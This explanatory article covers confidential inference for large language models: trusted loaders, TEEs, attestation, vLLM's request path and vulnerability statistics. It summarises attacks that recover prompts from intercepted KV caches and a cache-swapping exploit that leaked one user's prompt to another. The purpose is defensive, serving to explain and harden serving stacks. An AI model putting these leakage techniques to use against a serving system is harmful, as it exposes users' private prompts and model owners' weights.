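# Minimal trusted computing bases for AI serving: a small trusted loader in an untrusted stack

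## How a model is served and what has to be trusted

A trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware and software whose failure could break a stated security guarantee. For a service that runs a large language model, the guarantees are that no outsider can read the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and that only the user can read the prompts and answers. An ordinary service has a very large TCB, which includes the web server, the software that schedules requests, the libraries that software imports, and the operating system. In a minimal design, one small program called the trusted loader decrypts the weights and prompts, passes them to the accelerator (the GPU or similar chip that runs the model's arithmetic), and encrypts the results. All other software handles only encrypted data.

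*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) gives a reference design for protecting weights and user data while a model runs. It is a white paper by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular. Anthropic's shorter post from the same month, *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), describes a design the company was then working on, which splits the serving stack into a small loader and a large untrusted remainder. Anthropic called this early research and promised no product. In *Here is a GIFT* (2026), Shi, Wang and colleagues built a similar split for two existing serving systems and measured it.

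### The path of a request

Serving software differs between companies, but requests follow much the same path through it. vLLM is a convenient example because it is open source. It is a serving framework, meaning software that schedules, batches and routes requests to a model. vLLM's *Architecture Overview* describes six processes that typically run on a machine with four GPUs: one API server, one engine core and four GPU workers. Gordic, in *Inside vLLM*, follows the prompt "The capital of France is" through the code as it was in August 2025.

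The API server receives the request and tokenizes the prompt. It cuts the text into short pieces (tokens) and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. This doesn't conceal the prompt, since anyone with the vocabulary can turn the numbers back into text. A second framework, Dynamo, does the same work in its front end, as NVIDIA's *Dynamo Architecture Flow* shows.

The API server then passes the numbers to an engine core. If there are several, it picks the least busy, counting each waiting request as four running ones. Inside the engine core, a scheduler chooses which requests go into the next step and reserves space for each in the KV cache, which stores intermediate attention data so that the model doesn't have to process earlier tokens again. By default, vLLM allocates this space in blocks of 16 tokens, so a 17-token prompt takes two blocks.

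At start-up, the GPU workers, one process per GPU, load the weights into the accelerators' memory. For each step, a worker copies token numbers to the accelerator and launches kernels, the programs that run on it, such as matrix multiplication. The first pass (prefill) processes the whole prompt and produces one new token. Each later pass (decode) processes only the newest token and uses the KV cache for the earlier ones, but it still has to read all the weights. To save time, the worker joins many users' requests into one long sequence, and only position numbers and masks keep each user's tokens apart. Each new token goes back to the CPU, where the framework turns it into text and checks whether the answer is complete. The API server then sends the text to the user.

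| Place | Prompts and outputs in plaintext | Weights in plaintext |
|---|---|---|
| Network between user and service | No, if the connection uses encryption | Absent |
| API server | Yes, as text and token numbers | Absent |
| Engine core (scheduler) | Yes, as token numbers, for many users at once | Absent |
| GPU worker process on the CPU | Yes, as token numbers | Yes, while it loads them |
| Accelerator | Yes, as token numbers and intermediate data | Yes |
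| Disk | Only if the operator logs or stores them | No, if the owner encrypts the files |

Whoever controls the operating system under these processes can read their memory too.

Much of this access is unnecessary. Shi and colleagues observe that the CPU side of a serving system typically decides where and when data move without looking at the content, while the accelerator processes it. Queue lengths and block counts are enough to schedule a request. Some CPU jobs do need the content: tokenizing, looking for a phrase that ends the answer, or hashing a prompt's tokens to check whether its opening is already cached. A design that gives the framework only ciphertext has to move those jobs elsewhere or replace them.

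Plaintext here means unencrypted weights, prompts, outputs and intermediate data. Intermediate data are included because an attacker can use them to reconstruct the prompt. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) presents several ways to do this from an intercepted KV cache. One computes the input from the cache using the model's known weight matrices. Another generates cache entries for candidate inputs on a local copy of the model and looks for a match. A third appends an instruction such as "Repeat the previous content" to the intercepted cache, which makes the model output the earlier text. All three require some access to the model, which any attacker has if the weights are public but may not have if they are secret. The values passed between a model's layers can also reveal the prompt. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey, cites an attack that recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt from a middle layer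 of Llama-3 with a token-matching score of 86.88 out of 100. That is probably accurate enough to follow the consultation, though it is not a verbatim copy.

Readable data can also remain after a request finishes and leave the machine. When a request finishes, vLLM returns its cache blocks to a free pool but keeps the contents until another request needs the space, because a later prompt with the same opening can reuse them. Operators can also split prefill and decode between machines, which requires sending the KV cache over a network. According to vLLM's *Security* page, all traffic between machines, including these transfers, is insecure by default, and operators have to isolate the network themselves. A vLLM setting, off by default, also writes prompt text and token IDs to the debug log.

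### Why encryption leaves a gap

Encryption at rest protects files on a disk, and encryption in transit protects data on a network, but neither protects data during computation. Running a model consists largely of matrix multiplications, which need the actual values of the inputs and the weights, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out. Multiplying ordinary ciphertexts would produce meaningless results. The prompt and the weights therefore have to be unencrypted somewhere in memory while the model runs.

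Homomorphic encryption would in principle remove that need, because it lets a computer calculate on encrypted data. Given Enc(a) and Enc(b), the encrypted forms of two numbers, the computer can produce ciphertexts that decrypt to a + b and a × b without having access to a or b. A neural network consists mostly of additions and multiplications, so a server could run one on encrypted input and return an answer that only the user can decrypt.

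The obstacle to running large models under homomorphic encryption is the amount of computation. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. A model that uses 100 billion of them for every token performs roughly 100 billion multiplications per token, and homomorphic encryption replaces each with far heavier operations on far larger numbers. Steps other than addition and multiplication must also be approximated. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that the technique was not mature enough for the scale and speed that AI inference requires. Biderman, Narayan and Ré, in *Mind the Trust Gap*, divided existing privacy techniques into those that degrade the answers and those that run several orders of magnitude slower. Both teams were arguing for a hardware alternative, so their verdicts should be read with some caution, but the operation counts also suggest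 that homomorphic encryption is too slow.

### Trusted and trustworthy

Since plaintext has to exist somewhere, it matters which components could expose it. Security engineers call a component trusted if the guarantee fails when the component does. A component is trustworthy if it is unlikely to fail. In an ordinary service, the serving framework is trusted regardless of its quality, because it holds every user's tokens. Shi and colleagues describe a 2023 incident in which a bug in a caching system let some ChatGPT users see other users' chat titles and histories, and OpenAI took the service offline for a time. That caching code was trusted in this sense, although users did not know they depended on it. Calling the loader "trusted" likewise means only that the guarantee depends on it. Evidence that it is trustworthy has to come from code review, audits and proof of what is running.

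The TCB also depends on the guarantee. Anthropic describes two parts of its service that handle plaintext prompts: the API server and the inference server, which runs the model. Only the inference server receives the weights, so a bug in the API server can expose prompts but not weights. The loader takes over the inference server's work on plaintext, but in Anthropic's description the API server still decrypts each request, processes it and encrypts it again before passing it on. The loader therefore shrinks the TCB for weights more than it shrinks the TCB for prompts. Anthropic considers the API server's security equally important but treats it as a separate subject.

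### Isolation, proof and keys

A virtual machine is a computer made of software, with its own operating system, that shares physical hardware with other virtual machines. The hypervisor is the software that runs virtual machines on one physical computer and keeps them apart. It can normally read the memory of every virtual machine it runs, and so can whoever controls the hypervisor.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area that can prove what code it runs. Other software, including the operating-system kernel, cannot read its memory. The TEE also disables debugging features such as breakpoints and traces, which would otherwise let an outsider watch or alter the program.

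A confidential virtual machine is a whole virtual machine run as a TEE, with its memory closed to the hypervisor. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that the processor encrypts the memory and the application inside runs as it would anywhere else. By contrast, early TEEs such as Intel's SGX had little memory and required purpose-built software, according to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*.

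Attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which code started and in what configuration. It contains hashes (short fingerprints) of the software, called measurements. Changing a single byte of the software changes its hash, so anyone who knows the expected hash can compare the two to detect a change.

A keyserver releases decryption keys only to a program whose attestation it accepts. An attacker can start a modified loader on a machine they control, but without a key that loader has only ciphertext. Anthropic therefore has the keyserver make the final decision about whether an environment counts as trusted.

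### The parties and the attacker

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish three parties. The model owner, usually the organization that trained the model, wants to hide the weights and the architecture (the order and layout of the mathematical operations) from the other two. The data owner, who is the end user, wants to hide prompts and outputs from the other two. The service provider, typically a cloud company, has no secrets to protect in this scheme. It wants to host the service and assure the others that it cannot see their secrets. One company can fill more than one role. Anthropic owns its models and runs its own API on machines supplied by outside compute providers, so a Claude user who wants full secrecy has to consider both Anthropic and those providers.

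A service can hide the model's weights without hiding users' data, or the reverse. If the provider decrypts prompts on arrival and forwards them to a sealed inference program, the weights may stay secret, but the provider can read the prompts. Protecting weights may also require defending against states. A 2024 report from the research organization RAND defines five security levels for model weights, and the top two cover theft attempts by actors ranging from leading cyber-capable institutions to the most capable nation-states. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND strongly recommends TEE-based protection at both levels, when the technology is available.

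The threat model assumes that the attacker fully controls every machine and network outside the trusted part, including the storage that holds the encrypted weights. The attacker may be an outsider or an insider, and each party treats the others as attackers. The white paper adopts the wording of the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, which aims for reading data inside a TEE not to be "an economically or logically viable attack", so an adversary who values the weights highly enough may still find an attack worth paying for.

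Systems differ in which components they trust. The basic version of GIFT assumes that the serving framework may be arbitrarily malicious but trusts the operating system and the hypervisor. An extended version, GIFT-CC, trusts neither, and Shi and colleagues include a cloud administrator who inspects memory or tampers with the hardware among its attackers. Biderman and colleagues distrust the cloud provider and the data-centre operators but trust the user's computer and the chip makers, AMD and NVIDIA, along with their firmware. GIFT-CC also relies on the chip makers, because their hardware provides its isolation.

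### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

These measures mainly protect confidentiality, which means that nobody reads the data without permission. Integrity means that nobody alters the data or the computation unnoticed, and availability means that the service works when users need it. The loader cannot stop an attacker who controls the serving framework from delaying requests, dropping them or switching the service off.

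Keeping the weights confidential requires protecting the integrity of the loader's code, because an attacker who could alter it could make it send the weights out. Attestation addresses that danger. Shi and colleagues leave the integrity of the answers and denial of service out of scope, assuming that users can detect significantly degraded or incorrect outputs. That assumption is reasonable for gibberish but weak for a fluent answer that is wrong or comes from a cheaper model. Zero-knowledge proofs, which cryptographically prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, can show that a particular model produced an output, but according to MIRI they slow inference by several orders of magnitude.

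## Why a small, slow-changing trusted part limits the damage from bugs

Programmers introduce security flaws when they write or change code, so a large program that changes daily accumulates more flaws than a small one that rarely changes. Only a flaw in trusted code can expose plaintext. An operator can therefore reduce the number of dangerous flaws by giving the large, fast-changing software only ciphertext, even if that software has as many flaws as before.

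Anthropic applied this reasoning in its 2025 design, which lets engineers change the untrusted software often without affecting the security of the whole system. The loader looks like an accelerator to that software and doesn't depend on the details of any model's architecture, so a new kind of model should need new code only on the untrusted side.

### Where the idea comes from

The principle is about as old as computer security. In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data. It had to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough to analyse and test completely. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included "economy of mechanism" among their design principles. They argued that ordinary use doesn't reveal flaws that let intruders in, so someone has to inspect the code line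 by line, which is practical only if there is little of it. By the 1980s, the Orange Book, the US Department of Defense's criteria for secure systems, required designers to minimise the TCB (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, *The Jury Is In*, 2018).

The closest precedent for the loader is probably a change to OpenSSH, a program that administrators use to log in to remote machines. Its server needs full control of the machine to start a session for any user, but it also has to interpret messages from strangers on the internet. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes how to split the server into two processes. A large process without special rights handles the network traffic, and a small monitor with full rights performs a short list of operations for it, such as checking a password. An intruder who takes over the large process can only request operations on that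 list. However, the large process still handles the connection's contents in plaintext, so the split protects the machine more than the data. A trusted loader adds encryption to keep the data from a hijacked process.

### How large serving software is and how fast it changes

In their 2026 paper, Shi and colleagues counted lines of code and CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) for six widely used AI components. The last column of the table shows their CVE count divided by their line count.

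| Component | What it does | Lines of code | CVEs | CVEs per million lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Serves language models | 146,000 | 31 | 212 |
| PyTorch | Builds and runs neural networks | 2.4 million | 18 | 8 |
| Transformers | Supplies ready-made model code | 615,000 | 4 | 7 |
| ONNX | Exchanges models between tools | 128,000 | 4 | 31 |
| TensorFlow | Builds and runs neural networks | 1.9 million | 439 | 231 |
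| Triton Server | Serves models of many kinds | 78,000 | 7 | 90 |

The paper also cites at least one published exploit for each of the six. In the year before it appeared, developers made about 7,500 commits (recorded code changes) to vLLM and about 5,000 to SGLang, another serving framework. vLLM has 146,000 lines of its own code, compared with 5,600 in GIFT's loader, and a running copy of vLLM contains far more because it imports 244 dynamic libraries.

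CVE counts are a poor guide to which project is safer. TensorFlow has about 30 times as many CVEs per line as PyTorch, although the two do much the same job. Some of that gap may reflect how hard people have looked for flaws and how readily each project requests CVE numbers. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) likewise consider it futile to judge software quality from the raw number of flaws found. The survey supports the narrower conclusion that large serving components do have exploitable flaws and that an operator should expect more.

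### A worked example

A simple model shows how much the split could help:

expected new exploitable flaws per year = flaws per change × changes to trusted code per year

Suppose one change in 1,000 introduces an exploitable flaw and developers change the loader 50 times a year. Both numbers are illustrative, while the 7,500 commits come from a count. If flaws arise independently, the chance of at least one new flaw in a year is 1 − e^(−n), where n is the expected number of new flaws that year.

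| What is trusted | Changes per year | Expected new flaws per year | Average interval | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of vLLM | 7,500 | 7.5 | 7 weeks | 99.9% |
| A loader alone | 50 | 0.05 | 20 years | 5% |
| A loader and 500 kernel changes | 550 | 0.55 | 22 months | 42% |

The assumed rate is the right order of magnitude for vLLM. The software first came out in 2023, so its 31 CVEs amount to roughly ten a year, although some let an attacker crash the server but not read any data.

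The comparison between vLLM and the loader doesn't depend on the assumed rate, which cancels out. The loader would lose its advantage only if a change to it were 150 times as likely to introduce a flaw as a change to vLLM. It might be somewhat more likely, since code that handles keys and checks permissions is hard to write, but closer review should reduce the risk. Commit counts also exaggerate the gap a little, because many commits alter only documentation or tests. If only a third of vLLM's commits touched running code, the ratio would still be 50.

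The third row describes a more serious complication. Accelerator kernels process plaintext even in a split design, and developers often rewrite them for speed. If a faulty kernel can mix two users' data, each new kernel counts as a change to trusted code. With 500 such changes a year (again an illustrative number), the advantage falls from a factor of 150 to about 14. How often the trusted part changes therefore depends heavily on how the loader decides which kernels to run.

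### Do changes bring flaws?

Several studies of older software support the model's assumption that flaws come from changes. In *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics*, Shin, Meneely and colleagues examined the Firefox browser and the Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4 kernel, each with more than two million lines of code, and compared files that later needed a security fix with files that did not. The vulnerable files tended to be longer and to have gone through more changes.

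They then tried to predict which files were vulnerable, aiming to catch at least 70% of the vulnerable files while wrongly flagging fewer than 25% of the others. Models that used the amount of change met this target in over 90% of trials on Firefox and over half of those on Linux. Models that used complexity measures, including line counts, did so in over half of the Firefox trials and none of the Linux trials. Change predicted flaws better than size did, but neither was precise, since fewer than 5% of flagged files had a known vulnerability.

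*When a Patch Goes Bad* (Meneely, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2013) traced 68 vulnerabilities in the Apache web server to the 124 commits that had contributed to them over 17 years. Those commits changed more than twice as much code on average as other commits, even after the researchers adjusted for the size of the code. A commit was also twice as likely to contribute to a vulnerability if its author was new to the code. The number of commits is therefore a crude measure of risk, because fifty large rewrites of a loader by newcomers could be worse than several hundred small corrections by people who know it.

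These are correlations, and busy files may have more known flaws partly because more people examine them. Android provides a different kind of evidence, because around 2019 its developers began moving new work to memory-safe languages while leaving most of the old code alone. These languages rule out errors such as writing past the end of a buffer. Memory-safety flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to a projected 36 in 2024, according to Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (2024). Google (2024) reports that their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24%, although most of the code was still in unsafe languages. If old code had continued to produce flaws at the earlier rate, the total could hardly have fallen so far.

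Google attributes the fall to vulnerabilities decaying exponentially. If the average flaw survives for L years before someone fixes it, the fraction that remains after t years is e^(−t/L). With an average lifetime of 2.5 years, which Google used in a simulation based on Android and similar projects, the density of flaws in five-year-old code is 7.4 times lower than in new code. With an average lifetime of 4.1 years, it is 3.4 times lower. Google acknowledges that its parallel work on making the unsafe code safer may also have contributed to the fall.

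The longer lifetime comes from Alexopoulos and colleagues, who studied 5,914 CVEs in 11 open-source projects, including Linux, Firefox and OpenSSL. For 1,171 of them, other people had already identified the commit that introduced the flaw. For the rest, the researchers estimated the commit's date from the history of the lines the fix changed. Individual estimates can be wrong by years, but the errors largely cancel in an average. The mean lifetime was 1,501 days overall, about two years in Chromium and seven in OpenSSL. In the four projects where they compared ages, vulnerable code was younger than the code as a whole, which fits the claim that flaws concentrate in recent changes.

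Their results also suggest that writing a loader and leaving it alone is risky, because a flaw that slips in may stay for years. At a steady rate, the number of undiscovered flaws equals the number that arrive each year multiplied by their average lifetime in years. With the illustrative figures above and a lifetime of 4.1 years, a fully trusted vLLM would contain about 31 unknown exploitable flaws at any moment and the loader about 0.2. The loader's figure leaves out mistakes in its first version, which limiting later changes cannot prevent. The density of flaws in old code falls because people find and fix them, so a private loader that few outsiders examine may not mature as Android did.

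### What a smaller trusted kernel would have prevented

Biggs and colleagues asked how many real flaws a smaller trusted part would have made harmless. Linux keeps its drivers, file systems and network code inside the operating-system kernel, so a flaw in any of them can give an attacker control of everything. A microkernel keeps only basic functions in the kernel and runs the other services as separate programs with limited rights. The researchers put Linux at 26 million lines of code and seL4, the microkernel in their comparison, at about 9,000. seL4's family of microkernels took 20 years to grow from 6,000 lines to that size.

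They took all 115 Linux vulnerabilities with a "critical" severity rating as of late 2017 and imagined the same functions on top of a microkernel. For each flaw they asked whether an attacker could still harm a security-critical application that needed the network, storage and the display. Two authors judged each case separately, and the third decided where they disagreed. Of the 112 flaws they could classify:

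- 33 (29%) would have left the application unharmed.
- 12 (11%) lay in functions that any operating-system kernel has to perform. Only a formally verified one, with a mathematical proof that its code matches its specification, would have avoided them.
- 19 (17%) would have interrupted a service such as networking without exposing or altering data.
- 43 (38%) would still have let the attacker read or alter some of the application's data.
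- 5 (4%) would have been as dangerous as before.

The study is encouraging but describes a best case. The microkernel system was hypothetical, and Biggs and colleagues assumed a bug-free application designed to depend on other services as little as possible. They put the statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points. Heiser also helped create seL4, which gives him an interest in the result.

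The 38% matters most for AI serving. Separating services limits what a hijacked service can reach, but the attacker still gets whatever data the application has given that service. In one of the study's examples, a flaw in a Linux file system, CVE-2015-8961, could disclose every file on the machine. If an application had encrypted its files with a key the file system could not obtain, their contents would have stayed secret, although the attacker could still have crashed the file system. A trusted loader protects data from the serving framework in the same way.

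### Testing the argument on real bugs

The vLLM flaw CVE-2025-24357 let a malicious model file run its author's code on the server, because vLLM read model files with a Python function that can also execute instructions hidden in them. In an ordinary deployment, the attacker could then read prompts from the server's memory, but with a trusted loader the attacker would find only ciphertext there.

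Shi and colleagues used the same flaw for an attack that encryption alone would not stop. They replaced the vLLM function that looks up a request's KV cache blocks with a version that always returned the first request's blocks. When two emulated users sent "Hello, I am Alice" and "Hello, I am Bob" at the same time, both received an answer that began "Hello, Alice!" The theft happened entirely inside the accelerator, and the attacker never had to read plaintext on the CPU. A loader that only decrypted inputs and encrypted outputs would have sent Alice's data to Bob under Bob's own key. This is a confused deputy attack, in which an untrusted caller tricks a trusted program into misusing its authority. To contain it, the loader also has to check whose data each operation touches.

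The original flaw was in the vLLM function that loads weights, a job that the trusted loader takes over. If the loader's developers reused that function, they would bring the flaw into the TCB. They have to write code that treats the weights file as numbers and never as instructions.

Two more vLLM flaws from 2025 are in code that moves KV caches between machines. CVE-2025-47277 affected PyNcclPipe, and CVE-2025-32444 affected vLLM's connection to Mooncake, a separate cache system. Both flaws let vLLM execute instructions hidden in incoming network data while decoding it, so an attacker who could reach the right network port could run code on the server. If this transfer code had stayed on the untrusted side and carried only encrypted cache blocks, a loader would have protected the plaintext, though the attacker could still have disrupted the service. Moving the transfer code into the trusted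 part for speed would have removed that protection.

A loader would not have contained the ChatGPT leak of March 2023. Shi and colleagues attribute the leak to a bug in the serving system, which is true only in a broad sense. The application stores chat titles and histories, and OpenAI traced the fault to redis-py, an open-source library its servers used to fetch cached user information. After some cancelled requests, the library could return one user's data to another. The part of the service that runs the model had no role in the error, so splitting it would not have prevented the leak. Encrypting each user's history with a key available only on that user's devices could have contained the bug, but this would require redesigning the application as well as adding a loader.

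A loader would also not have kept ChatGPT conversations out of Google search results in 2025, another case Shi and colleagues mention. Users had shared those conversations through public links, and encryption inside the server cannot protect published text.

### Whether line counts mean anything

A critic could object that line count is a poor measure of danger. The flaw in vLLM's model loading was an unsafe setting in a function call, which could just as easily occur in a 500-line program. The CVE table also supports this objection, since flaws per line differ more than 30-fold between components.

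The programming language may matter more than size. In *Rust in Android*, Vander Stoep (2025) estimates that Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with 0.2 for Rust, a memory-safe language. At those rates, 5,600 lines would contain between five and six such flaws in C and about 0.001 in Rust, the language of GIFT's loader. The comparison probably overstates Rust's advantage, because the Rust estimate is based on a single flaw in about five million lines, which Google fixed before release, and on newer code that people have had less time to examine. About 4% of Android's Rust code is also in "unsafe" blocks, where programmers can perform operations that the compiler can't fully check. A loader that must communicate with an accelerator's driver may need a larger share.

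Rust also does little against the kinds of error described above. A loader in memory-safe Rust could still accept the wrong KV cache blocks and send Alice's data to Bob. For such mistakes, it is more useful to examine what an untrusted caller can request. GIFT's loader exposes 32 interfaces, for tasks such as copying memory and launching kernels. That count is only a rough measure of what an attacker could do, because an interface that launches any kernel gives an attacker much more power than one that reserves memory.

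The objection therefore weakens the line count as a measure of safety, but it weakens the case for a small loader less, because size still determines how much work a thorough review takes. A few engineers can read 5,600 lines in full and reread every change, which they could not do for several million lines with thousands of changes a year.

### Whether one flaw in the loader exposes everything

The other objection is that the split puts all the secrets in one component. The loader holds the users' keys and the plaintext weights, and an operator would presumably run the same version on every machine. Attackers would know which component to target, and one exploitable flaw in it could expose the keys and weights on every machine.

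A flaw in the trusted loader can expose every machine that runs it, but an ordinary server has the same weakness, because its serving framework holds every user's tokens, loads the weights and runs on every machine. Moving that sensitive work into a small loader removes most of the places where a fatal flaw could occur. It adds some new ones in the code that manages keys and checks requests, though far fewer if the loader stays small. An outside attacker may also need two flaws, one to take over the framework and another to break the loader behind it. An attacker who already controls the machine needs only the flaw in the loader.

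According to Heiser in *seL4*, the main benefit of small size is that it makes formal verification feasible. Developers have proved that the roughly 9,000 lines of seL4 match its specification. GIFT's loader is smaller, so a similar proof might be possible, but Shi and colleagues don't report one. Small size still doesn't guarantee correct code, though. Heiser notes that researchers have found critical vulnerabilities in operating systems built on commercial microkernels, including QNX and INTEGRITY.

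A proof would cover only the properties in its specification. If the specification omitted the requirement that the loader keep Alice's cache away from Bob, a verified loader could still leak it. The proof would also assume that the hardware and firmware work correctly. Biggs and colleagues classified one touchscreen-driver flaw, CVE-2017-0563, as unaffected by the choice of operating system because it allowed an attacker to replace a phone's firmware and take control before the operating-system kernel started.

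## What the trusted loader does with weights and prompts

A trusted loader can stay small only if it has little to do. Anthropic gives it two jobs. It decrypts incoming data and sends it to the accelerator, and it starts computations there and returns the results in encrypted form. Most of the inference server, which runs the model, stays on the untrusted side, and that would include the kind of scheduling and batching that vLLM does.

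The loader must decrypt weights and prompts, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic require that it do nothing with them that inference doesn't strictly need. They also limit its communication to one predefined channel to the host computer, so it can't fetch files or contact a keyserver directly. Untrusted programs on the host relay its messages, which is safe if the messages are encrypted and the loader properly checks who is at the other end.

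### The path of the weights

The model owner encrypts the finished weights and puts them in ordinary storage, which can be less secure than the loader because a thief would get only ciphertext. When a machine starts serving the model, programs on the host copy the encrypted files to the loader. The loader obtains the key from a keyserver, decrypts the weights and copies them to the accelerator's memory. Running the model doesn't require the weights anywhere else, so the loader never releases them. Anthropic describes weights as a simpler case than prompts, since weights travel in one direction and every prompt produces an answer that has to leave the machine.

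Most of the loader's decryption therefore happens at start-up. A model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 200 GB, while a 1,000-token prompt in GIFT's encrypted format takes up 16 KB.

The protection begins only when the owner encrypts the weights. If the model was trained outside a TEE, an unencrypted copy existed beforehand, and a forgotten backup of it would defeat the scheme. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either destroying the unencrypted copy as soon as the encrypted one is ready or training the model inside a TEE. They also warn that encrypted weights are still worth stealing, since a thief can store them and wait for the key to leak or for someone to break the cipher.

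### The path of a prompt

In Anthropic's design, a prompt and its answer pass through five stages:

1. The request is already encrypted when it reaches Anthropic's servers.
2. The API server decrypts it, turns the text into tokens, does most of the other processing that a request needs, and encrypts the result.
3. The inference server receives the ciphertext, decides when to run the request, and passes it to the loader.
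4. The loader decrypts the tokens and sends them to the accelerator.
5. The loader encrypts the completion (the model's answer) before it leaves, and the ciphertext travels back towards the user through the API server.

Anthropic encrypts prompts again after the API server has had them in plaintext, to keep them from an attacker who has taken over only the inference server, which is a separate system. This goal is narrower than hiding prompts from the provider, for which the white paper concludes that re-encryption on the way to the TEE would be pointless if the provider decrypts prompts on arrival, since it already has them.

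### A virtual accelerator

An ordinary serving framework controls an accelerator with a few kinds of command, which reserve memory on the chip, copy data there, launch kernels and copy the results back. Anthropic's design puts the loader between the framework and the chip, in its own virtual machine. The hypervisor blocks the inference server from accessing that machine's memory. An intruder with full control of the inference server, including its operating system, would still have to break out through the hypervisor or find a flaw in the loader.

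The loader appears to the inference server as a "virtual accelerator". The server sends it commands as it would to a real chip, and the loader carries them out on the actual hardware, decrypting and encrypting data along the way. The loader runs only programs signed by Anthropic's build system.

Anthropic hasn't published the virtual accelerator's list of commands, but GIFT, by Shi and colleagues, shows one way to build something similar. A framework normally controls an NVIDIA GPU through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming its chips. GIFT intercepts those CUDA calls and redirects them to the loader through shared memory. It changes fewer than 120 lines in each of two frameworks, vLLM and DistServe, to record which user each request belongs to and to call the loader's own functions. For vLLM that is less than 0.1% of the code. Replacing tokens with ciphertext would have required far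 larger changes if the frameworks' decisions depended heavily on the content of prompts.

Letting the accelerator decrypt everything itself would be simpler, since the host software would only forward ciphertext and wouldn't need its own TEE. Anthropic explored the loader because not all accelerators fully supported confidential computing. According to elsiejang1's personal newsletter, *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs, and the TPUs do not yet support confidential computing. A CPU-side loader can work with all of these chips, though each type presumably needs its own driver beneath the loader.

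### Why the loader contains nothing about a particular model

The loader's code does not have to reflect how many layers a language model has, how it computes attention, or how it divides work between specialised parts. It treats any model as arrays of numbers to decrypt and programs to run on them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect that a well-designed loader could serve a wide range of models and might not need frequent changes.

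Keeping the loader generic also protects secrets. The loader's program file isn't secret, because the model owner, the provider and ideally the users should all be able to inspect it. Anyone who has the file can reverse-engineer it, so a model's architecture or a key written into the code would soon become public. Such secrets have to be sent to the loader encrypted, while it is running.

The white paper and Anthropic's post differ on how much of the model's architecture stays hidden. In the white paper, the architecture arrives encrypted with the weights, and the loader runs the model itself. In Anthropic's version, the untrusted inference server directs the virtual accelerator. If the server chooses each kernel and their order, whoever controls the server can learn much of the architecture. Packaging a whole model as one encrypted program would hide more, but Anthropic doesn't say whether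 it does this. Anthropic promises to keep weights and user data confidential but doesn't promise the same for the architecture, so the virtual accelerator probably trades some secrecy for flexibility.

A generic loader also has a harder time recognising misuse. It has no description of a correct run of the model, so a command to read Bob's cache while computing Alice's answer looks like any other command. GIFT handles this by giving the loader information about kernels but not about models. For each kernel, a rule describes which inputs can affect which outputs. Shi and colleagues wrote rules for 29 families of kernels, which cover the versions of Qwen-2.5, Llama-3, Gemma-2, OPT, GPT-2 and Phi-3 that the two frameworks support. A new model needs new rules only if it uses a new kind of kernel. The claim that the trusted part seldom changes therefore holds best when model developers reuse familiar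 operations.

### How the framework handles data it cannot read

The serving framework controls where data goes and when each computation runs. The accelerator does the computation, including choosing the next token. One of GIFT's example kernels, FindMax, finds the highest of the model's scores for every possible next token and returns its position, so the framework never needs the scores.

Suppose Alice sends a prompt of 37 tokens and Bob sends one of 20, and the framework puts both in the same batch. Anthropic hasn't published its data format, so this example uses GIFT's. Each user has a separate key, shared only with the loader. For each token, GIFT writes the token's number as a 64-bit value, adds 64 random bits, and encrypts the resulting 128 bits (16 bytes) as one block. The random bits make two occurrences of the same token look different, so the framework can't count repeated words.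 Because each token is a separate block, the framework can still append a new token or split a long prompt.

| Information | Alice's request | Bob's request | Available to the scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Alice | Bob | Yes |
| Length | 37 tokens | 20 tokens | Yes |
| Size of the encrypted prompt | 592 bytes | 320 bytes | Yes |
| KV cache blocks, 16 tokens each | 4, 9 and 11 | 2 and 7 | Yes |
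| Position in the batch | 1 to 37 | 38 to 57 | Yes |
| Subject of the prompt | A medical question | A draft contract | No |
| Token numbers | 37 numbers | 20 numbers | No |
| Contents of the cache blocks | Attention data | Attention data | No |

The scheduler first checks that five cache blocks are free and assigns them. The framework then joins the 57 encrypted tokens into one sequence and calls the loader to run the model on it, labeling the first 37 tokens as Alice's and the rest as Bob's. The loader decrypts each part with its owner's key and copies the 57 token numbers to the accelerator. The kernels process both prompts and produce one new token for each. The loader encrypts Alice's token with Alice's key and Bob's with Bob's key, and returns two 16-byte blocks.

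The framework appends each block to the right request and schedules the next pass, which processes only the two new tokens. It can plan memory by counting tokens. Bob's two cache blocks hold 32 tokens, so his request will need a third block when the model processes the thirteenth token of his answer. When an answer is complete, the loader returns a special ciphertext that the framework recognises as the end, so the framework can free the cache blocks for other requests.

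If the accelerator runs short of memory, the framework can have the loader move Alice's cache blocks elsewhere and bring them back later. GIFT's loader keeps the moved blocks in its own protected memory, where the framework can't read them. The cache is far larger than the prompt. At about 400 KB per token, Shi and colleagues' figure for a 13-billion-parameter OPT model, Alice's 37 tokens would produce roughly 15 MB.

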